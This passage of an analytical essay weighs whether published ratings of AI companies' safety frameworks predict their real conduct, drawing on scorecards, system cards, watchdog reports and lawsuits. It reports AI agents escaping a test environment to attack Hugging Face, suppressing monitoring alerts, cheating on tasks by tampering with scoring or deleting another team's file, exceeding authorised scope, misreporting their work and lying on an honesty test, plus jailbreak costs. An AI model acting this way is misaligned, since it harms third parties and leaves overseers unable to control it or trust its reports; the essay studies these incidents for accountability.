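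In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at its highest capability level. Outsiders can therefore see that a model reached that level and that development continued. They can less easily judge whether the new controls were good enough to make a halt unnecessary, because that depends on safeguards inside the company. They know this much because OpenAI chose to tell them. In its response to FLI's survey, OpenAI had said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. A company that crosses a threshold and continues without disclosing it has the same public record as one whose models never came close.

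### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how companies acted on a set of promises, using only public documents. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect model weights, and mark AI-generated images and sound. Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. The three indicators for protecting weights were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

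Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so that companies controlled their own scores by deciding what to publish.

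The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with four, or 13.3%. Weight security had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17%. (Wang and colleagues give 22.9% in one passage, but the scores they list average 17%.) Eleven companies, including Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere, scored 0% on weight security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 66.7%.

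These eleven zeros mean that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the companies left their models unprotected. A company might have done nothing, or it might have strong security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. It might have published the evidence somewhere the researchers didn't look, since companies often bury or remove old pages. The commitment might also barely apply, because some of the signatories largely don't develop models. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

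A zero for saying nothing about weight security should still make a rater somewhat more suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence of poor security than a known theft or a failed audit. At least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so it is possible to say something useful on every point without helping thieves. A company with good security also has a commercial reason to mention it, because customers care.

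A good score can mislead too. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation there. To treat companies consistently, Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Their scores therefore measure documented steps towards a promise rather than adherence to it.

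### Do evaluation reports support their conclusions?

Much of the evidence that companies publish about their conduct is in the test results in their system cards. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported results that often looked alarming, but concluded that their models were safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

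His first example was OpenAI's report on o3. The model came close to the maximum score on one of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman did accept that Google DeepMind's results on cyberattacks were low enough to suggest safety, although the company hadn't said what score would worry it.

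Stein-Perlman also doubted the companies' elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. If testers give a model too few tools or attempts, they will underestimate what a determined user could do with it. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once it allowed the model several attempts. He called his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that a reported score can be far too low, but not how often this happens.

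Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, provide more systematic support. They compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a published standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed at the time. None of the three stated concretely what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and none fully described how testers elicited the model's best performance. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

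They also showed how the format of a test can hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required them to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A rater who had read only the original report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

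Later system cards answer part of this criticism. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5's main reasoning model, according to the *GPT-5* card. A company that treats its model as dangerous no longer has to prove that it isn't, so Stein-Perlman's complaint about biology doesn't apply to those models. But the company now has to show that its safeguards work. The same is true of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026).

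Companies have also become clearer about what would count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which would put a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. One is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains its conclusion about automated AI research partly by saying that the model is not close to replacing the company's own research scientists and engineers. This test is more meaningful than an unexplained score, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic can apply it.

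The cards are also long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's at more than 200 pages, and Anthropic publishes separate risk reports too. Stein-Perlman's complaint about unexplained conclusions is therefore weaker than it was in 2025. His complaint about elicitation has weakened less, because unless independent testers had access to the same model, a reader still depends on the company's account of how hard its own testers tried.

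### How much does a detailed framework prove?

Even with all these limits, a detailed framework may be a good sign, because companies that take safety seriously may be more likely to write one. But the sign could be very weak. In an invented example, 50 of 100 companies follow their frameworks. Of those 50, 80% publish a detailed framework, and so do 60% of the other 50. That makes 70 companies with detailed frameworks, of which 40, or 57%, follow them, compared with 50% of all companies.

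Seventy companies then publish a detailed framework: 40 that follow it and 30 that don't. A rater who picks one of the 70 at random has this chance of finding a company that keeps its word:

40 ÷ (40 + 30) = 57%

Before reading the framework, the rater would have put the chance that the company follows it at 50%. Reading it raises that to only 57%, because many companies that ignore their frameworks also write good ones. A missing or sketchy framework would be more informative. Only ten of the 30 companies without a detailed framework follow what they have, so the chance would fall to 33%.

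The result depends on how much more often companies that follow their frameworks publish detailed ones than other companies do. If 80% of adherent companies and 20% of the others did so, a detailed framework would raise the chance that a company is adherent from 50% to 80%. An independent check with inside access could be more informative. If 90% of adherent companies and 10% of the others passed it, a pass would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

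Collecting more documents helps less when the same policy team wrote them all, because they are not independent signs. If a framework, a system card and a survey answer were independent, and each were as informative as the framework in the first example, together they would raise the chance from 50% to about 70%.

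## Do higher-scoring companies keep their commitments better?

No published study compares developers' framework scores with how faithfully they followed the frameworks, so there are no real percentages to replace the invented ones in the example of 100 companies. SaferAI provides the scores, but such a study would also need a verified record of whether each company did what it wrote, and most companies have no such record. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk claims with inside access, but evidence about one company can't establish a correlation.

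Even if auditors checked all twelve companies in SaferAI's table, the sample would be small. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With twelve companies, it has to reach about 0.6 before researchers would normally rule out chance, so they could easily miss a real but modest link between good frameworks and good conduct.

### The nearest study

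Wang and colleagues come closest to answering this question, with their scores for the White House commitments. Their six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. SaferAI has scored the frameworks of these six and of two other companies in the study, NVIDIA and Cohere. Those two rank lowest of the eight in both sets of scores. If the two sets were unrelated, the same two companies would rank lowest in both about one time in 28.

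Policy staffing, rather than good faith, could explain this pattern. Both teams scored what companies had published, so a company with a large policy staff would do well with both, whether or not it kept its promises. The six were also the first of the eight to sign, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wang and colleagues found that early signatories and Forum members tended to score higher. The margin in SaferAI's scores is also small, with NVIDIA at 16% and Microsoft and Amazon at 18%.

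We also don't know what the companies would have done without the commitments. A company can currently get full marks for promising to do what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months what they did about each promise, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

### Known lapses

Broken promises would be better evidence, because companies don't want to advertise them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, keeps a list of changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher describes the list's main cases at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The table below shows some of these cases, and a few others, alongside SaferAI's scores. The scores are only the closest available in time. For example, xAI's is for the framework it finished in August 2025,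 a month after it released Grok 4.

| Company | SaferAI score | Date | Episode | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | February 2026 | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without safeguards that its framework required | OpenAI's safety report on the model |
| OpenAI | 33% | June to September 2026 | Published no risk tiers for three releases | OpenAI's system cards |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | March 2025 | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it | Publication dates |
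| Google DeepMind | 20% | February 2026 | Updated Deep Think without publishing new risk evaluations | A jump in a benchmark score |
| xAI | 16% | August 2025 | Finished its framework six months late | Publication dates |
| xAI | 16% | July 2025 | Released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing its model card | Publication dates |
| xAI | 16% | August 2025 | Released Grok Code Fast 1 above its own limit for dishonesty | The model's published score |

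xAI has the lowest score of the three companies and the plainest lapses. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the finished version left out thresholds that the draft had contained. Dropping a threshold from a draft breaks no promise, but it leaves the company with less to break.

The finished version did set one clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models do. Unless the framework already made an exception for coding models, this is the clearest breach in the table. SaferAI's criteria reward measurable limits, which also let outsiders detect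 breaches like this one. xAI's score for risk analysis and evaluation was 21%, as high as Anthropic's.

Google's lapses are harder to judge. It had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' safety tests, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published nothing about the model's safety until April. Google called the first release experimental, which is a poor excuse when the public can already use the model. xAI took even longer, publishing Grok 4's model card on 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release.

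The Deep Think case depends on what counts as a new model. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and it scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If Google ran the further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders can confirm only that it didn't publish them at the time.

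Anthropic, which has the highest score, is missing from the table because the Midas Project accuses it of changing its rules rather than breaking them. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thinner framework to satisfy the law. Two months later, it dropped the commitment to pause from its older framework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in, but such pressure makes any comparison of frameworks with conduct less reliable. A company with a strict if-then commitment has a strong reason to decide that the "if" hasn't happened, and if it's wrong, it will still appear to have kept its commitment.

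These cases give framework ratings a little support, since the lowest scorer of the four has the plainest lapses and the highest scorer has no clear breach. But OpenAI faces much more serious accusations than Anthropic, even though their scores are within a point of each other. Also, nobody has checked all twelve companies for lapses with equal care. Cohere, which scored 8%, may have no lapse in the table only because the Midas Project's article doesn't cover it.

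### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity, and the framework links that rating to safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research.

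OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity.

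OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule from the start, but it explained the rule in the safety report for a model that the broader reading would have delayed. SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework the second-highest score in the industry, and OpenAI now calls that framework unclear about when a major safeguard applies. Stelling and colleagues had warned that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

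The second accusation, made in September 2026, is simpler. It concerns another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published that May to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for every category. The system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

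OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, so this reply doesn't settle the matter. Anyone can check that the cards lack tiers, so this accusation depends less on interpretation than the first. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, and California would have to decide whether that satisfies the law. SaferAI's 33% score is for the Preparedness Framework, so it doesn't measure how well OpenAI drafted the document at issue.

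Some commitments can be checked by comparing dates. OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework in 17 months when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI could have reviewed the framework during that time without changing it. It is harder to explain why the new safeguards came after the rating when OpenAI had planned to write them beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the framework needed updating, and it slowed training in the meantime.

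The most serious accusation concerns OpenAI's internal testing. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards could not contain the models. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

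A complaint contains only one side's allegations. If California proves them, they will be far better evidence of whether OpenAI followed its policies than a campaigner's reading of a system card, because the state can demand internal records. Some of the policies in the complaint may be ones that OpenAI never published and no rater has seen.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI has also done things that count in its favour. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, according to the Wall Street Journal (cited in The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's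 head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

Much of this is OpenAI's own account, but it is more credible than most self-reported practice because the decision was costly and outsiders could see that the launch didn't happen. The decision also shows that OpenAI cared about more than launch dates, though safety may not have been its only motive. California's attorney general had announced an investigation of the company that month, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

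SaferAI's method gives 3.25 points out of 100 for a perfectly worded policy of pausing development, but none for holding back a finished model unless the company writes a new clause about it. The Future of Life Institute closed its evidence file on 3 June, so its current grades can't reflect the decision. The next edition could, but none of the institute's 37 indicators covers whether a company has ever cancelled a release on safety grounds, so a reviewer would have to raise the point unprompted, perhaps when grading governance.

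Tests of released models might reward OpenAI indirectly. Nobody outside the company can test GPT-6.1 Astra, so that model's faults don't count against OpenAI. GPT-6.2, the Astra model that OpenAI released in November, does very well on a public test of cheating, but that result doesn't show that OpenAI rejected a worse model first.

It is less clear that OpenAI was following its own framework when it made the decision. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and neither of the two evaluations fits neatly into those categories. OpenAI seems to have applied a standard beyond its published one, much like the staff of Birch, the invented company, who twice stopped a launch when no written rule required it.

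OpenAI's board has also intervened. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know which models were involved or why. Kolter's testimony was under oath, so it is stronger evidence than a blog post, but it became public only because of a lawsuit about something else.

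### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

If ratings measured conduct well, different raters should reach similar results. SaferAI and FLI rank the five companies they both cover in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The only difference is that SaferAI places Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI places it just behind. But this agreement is not independent confirmation, because FLI uses SaferAI's evidence for one of its six domains.

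Scores from AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's one-man scorecard, differ more sharply from SaferAI's. SaferAI gives Meta and Google DeepMind almost the same score, 21% and 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives them 5% and 20%. The two scales measure different things, so Google DeepMind's matching scores are a coincidence, and the gap between the companies on each scale matters more.

The difference comes mainly from what each rater counts. SaferAI grades only the framework, and Meta's framework covers about as much as Google DeepMind's. Stein-Perlman's list also covers technical safety research, and Google DeepMind does far more of that than Meta. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows the same split within a single index. Google DeepMind gets a C for its framework and Meta gets a C-. Google DeepMind gets a D for existential safety and Meta gets an F, in a category where FLI draws on Stein-Perlman's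 record of companies' safety research. Google DeepMind is also well ahead on risk assessment and information sharing.

SaferAI's results changed when it narrowed what it counted. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in the October 2024 round, but that Meta was ahead by July 2025. The first round also counted research papers and system cards, although Semafor described the two rounds as the same analysis. By the second round, Meta had improved its written framework, and SaferAI had stopped counting much of what Google DeepMind was good at. Google DeepMind correctly objected that the result left out some of its safety work.

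Of the two ratings, AI Lab Watch's is the better guide to companies' conduct, but it rests on one person's judgement and is more than a year old. It doesn't measure whether companies keep their commitments either. A company can publish excellent safety research and still release a model before finishing the tests it promised.

### Framework scores and tests of released models

Some organisations test companies' models instead of assessing their documents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The result is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up storage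 deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers combined known tricks into many attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They looked for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking, and estimated the cost of finding one.

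The next table compares both sets of results with SaferAI's scores. Gray Swan's figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Developer | Framework score | Runs with cheating | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | None found; over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) |
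| OpenAI | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | None found; over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 16% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | $58 (Grok 4.5) |

The orders largely agree. On cheating, only Anthropic and OpenAI change places. To calculate the rank correlation, take the difference between each developer's two ranks and square it. The squares add up to 2, and for four developers the formula gives:

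1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8

FAR.AI's results fit even better, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied at the top, Google third and xAI last.

However, four developers are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those would match SaferAI's order at least as well as Gray Swan's results do, so chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

The correlation also depends on which model represents each company. Gray Swan found that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than Grok. If Flash represents Google in the table, Google drops to last place and the correlation falls to 0.6. A third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and a single score for Google's framework can't explain that difference.

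Results also depend on the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit to it when asked. A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't mean that a model will behave well in harder ones. Similarly, FAR.AI held back some attacks and warns that surviving the rest does not certify a model as secure.

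Even a strong correlation between framework scores and model behaviour would not show that companies with good frameworks follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI have large safety teams, which could write a detailed policy and train a model to refuse dangerous requests even if the company ignored that policy when deciding what to release. A company could also follow its framework exactly and release a model that cheats constantly, if the framework doesn't mention cheating. A model's behaviour is evidence of whether a company keeps its commitments only where the framework covers that behaviour, as xAI's did with its limit on lying.

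Gray Swan and FAR.AI test the models that customers use, so their results can't show how a company handles its unreleased ones. OpenAI's released model has the lowest cheating rate in the table, but agents running on experimental models inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Hugging Face's investigation, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The California Attorney General says OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from such models during training and experiments.

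### Open companies supply the evidence against themselves

The public record of lapses is also biased against companies that disclose their problems, because much of it comes from those disclosures. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with OpenAI's safety report, and the case against Grok Code Fast 1 rests on a published test score. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring. Boone reported that the attorney general cited that disclosure in the lawsuit the following month.

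Even a company that discloses a lot may disclose only a small part of what happened. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. If that is right, outsiders knew of about a third at most. No similar count is public for any other developer in the table, so nobody can say whether 80 is unusually high.

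Counting only disclosed breaches can make the company that better follows its framework look worse. Suppose one company breaks its framework ten times in a year and discloses six of the breaches, while another breaks its framework twenty times and discloses two. The first company would have three times as many breaches on the public record despite committing half as many.

Firm promises have a similar effect because they give a company more to break. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no framework to break, so they would come first in a ranking by fewest breaches.

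Openness therefore distorts the two kinds of evidence in opposite directions. A study like that of Wang and colleagues gives a company a point for publishing proof of something it did, so openness makes good scores and good conduct appear to go together. In a count of known lapses, a more open company has more lapses to count, so companies with good scores may appear to behave worse than they do. The two errors can't be relied on to cancel if the evidence is combined, because nobody knows how large either one is.

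The bias is smallest for promises to publish something by a certain time, because a company can't hide the absence of a public document. The Midas Project lists no lapse by Anthropic on those promises, while Google was late with a safety report, and xAI was late with both its framework and its model card for Grok 4. SaferAI's scores would predict roughly this order. OpenAI fits less well, because it scored one point below Anthropic but failed to publish risk tiers three times, if the *Frontier Governance Framework* required them.

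## Do ratings lead companies to write better, to act better, or neither?

A company that wants a better grade for its safety framework can rewrite the framework or change what its staff do. Rewriting usually takes less work, and the rater is certain to see the result. Economists encountered the same problem in designing pay long before anyone rated AI companies.

### Rewarding one task out of two

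In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher, for example, prepares pupils for tests and encourages their curiosity, but only the tests produce scores. If the employer starts paying for the measured task, the worker gains more from each hour spent on it and so takes time from the unmeasured one. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured task matters enough, an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only what it can measure.

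With safety ratings, reputation takes the place of pay. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer with the careful framework, has ten people to divide between drafting the framework and carrying it out. The work of *d* drafters is worth √*d* to the company, and the work of *m* implementers is worth 3√*m*. (The square roots mean that each extra person adds less than the one before.) Alder does best with one drafter and nine implementers:

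√1 + 3√9 = 10

Then a rater begins to grade frameworks, and drafting becomes three times as valuable to Alder. The old split is now worth 3√1 + 3√9 = 12, but an even split is worth more:

3√5 + 3√5 ≈ 13.4

Alder therefore moves four people from implementation to drafting. Its grade goes up and its safeguards get worse.

This result assumes that the size of Alder's staff is fixed. If its board responds to the publicity by paying for 18 people, nine will draft and nine will implement, so implementation keeps all its staff. The result also assumes that better text doesn't make implementation more valuable, but a company may suffer more for neglecting a safeguard it has publicly promised. If such a promise doubled the value of implementation to 6√*m*, Alder would choose two drafters and eight implementers, close to its original split.

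Companies are unlikely to move half their safety staff into drafting, since the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored total only a little over 100 pages. A more realistic danger is that a good grade satisfies customers, journalists and legislators, who then stop asking whether the company has done the safety work.

### Credit for a plan

Raters have known about this problem for some time. After Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a reader who had given feedback on the project complained that it required specific safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities, that weren't worthwhile for the low-risk models of the time. The reader thought a company should get credit for a credible plan to add such safeguards once its models became powerful. Stein-Perlman agreed and suggested giving the points to a company that said or showed it was prepared and had set a reasonable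 threshold for acting.

The reader then saw that this would let a company get points "by just saying you'll do something". For security, the reader wanted to give no credit for plans and to require a company to demonstrate that its model weights were safe. Even if well-funded attackers had tried and failed to break into a server, the reader would count that as only partial proof.

The worst dangers that frameworks cover lie in the future, so a rater who gives no credit for plans will penalise companies for not doing things they have no reason to do yet. A rater who does give credit has to judge whether the company intends to follow its plans. Stelling and colleagues concede that public assessment may encourage "strong commitments made primarily for reputational benefit", and they suggest further research on whether companies with stronger commitments also have better documented practices.

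### The case for grading text

One defence of grading a framework's text is that specific promises let outsiders catch a company breaking them. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that he expected the commitments to motivate companies without being ironclad, because a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had itself associated with safety.

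Embarrassment doesn't always work. xAI's precise limit on lying made its breach with Grok Code Fast 1 visible, but not costly enough to prevent.

The evidence that a written policy can force decisions inside a company is stronger. Anthropic's old policy grouped required safeguards into tiers, and the tier called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) included strong protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved its current protection without something very like this policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy required such protection.

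Putting the filters into use then required work from much of the company. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and customers who wanted exemptions. Companies that sold Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, they cooperated because there was a written goal and a named officer responsible for it. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

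This account comes from Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, but he doesn't present it as a complete success and is unsure whether the protection was worth all the effort. Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required for information security. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others thought it meant something easier. Karnofsky worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and neglected many duller improvements. ASL-4, the next level, was largely undefined and seemed out of reach, and the urgency disappeared.

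The policy therefore seems to have worked best where it set a clear goal that staff believed they could meet. Karnofsky also warns of "goodharting", here meaning working to satisfy the letter of a requirement rather than its purpose. He expects it when a requirement seems unreasonable to the people carrying it out. Compliance can also take safety-minded employees away from more important work, as in Alder's case.

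But these are effects of a framework, not of a rating. Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, about a year before SaferAI published its first ratings. Ratings can contribute to results like these only if they lead companies to write policies they wouldn't otherwise have written.

Stelling and colleagues defend their scores on more modest grounds, saying that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever the company does in private. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers publish. A company could make that promise in one sentence, and its absence is useful to a tester deciding whether to work with the company.

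This defence is weaker if ratings change only the text of frameworks. In the earlier invented example, 80% of the companies that followed their frameworks had published detailed ones, compared with 60% of the others. If ratings raised the 60% to 80%, knowing whether a company had published a detailed framework would no longer help predict whether it followed its framework.

### Have the frameworks improved?

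Most companies probably aren't writing for the graders, because they haven't collected the easiest points. Nine of the twelve got 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven got 0% for internal audit. The median score is only 18%, even though SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for every mark it gives.

A low median is weak evidence on its own because it doesn't show how scores have changed. The typical framework might have scored 5% if nobody had been grading. SaferAI's criteria are also demanding, and some of the points would be expensive to earn honestly. For example, a company that promises an independent audit function has to hire auditors or break its promise.

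Revisions are better evidence, and some of them weakened the frameworks. Besides making its safety cases optional to update, Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three councils that oversaw its framework with "appropriate governance function". One of its thresholds had been a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares the acceleration with unspecified "historical rates". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and said it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. These and similar edits lowered Google DeepMind's marks on four of SaferAI's criteria and xAI's on five.

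A company trying to raise its score would not have made these edits, whatever the reasons for them. For these two companies at least, the reward for good drafting did not outweigh whatever they gained from looser wording.

The Future of Life Institute's grades changed in a more complicated way. The table compares its grades for frameworks with its grades for risk assessment, the domain meant to cover tests that companies have actually carried out. It includes the eight companies that appear in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions.

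| Company | Frameworks, 2025 | Frameworks, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2025 | Risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | F |

Three companies improved on frameworks and two got worse. On risk assessment, only Meta improved and six got worse. This is roughly what Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict if companies were putting more effort into text and less into testing. However, FLI gives the two domains equal weight, so its index gives companies no reason to move effort from one to the other.

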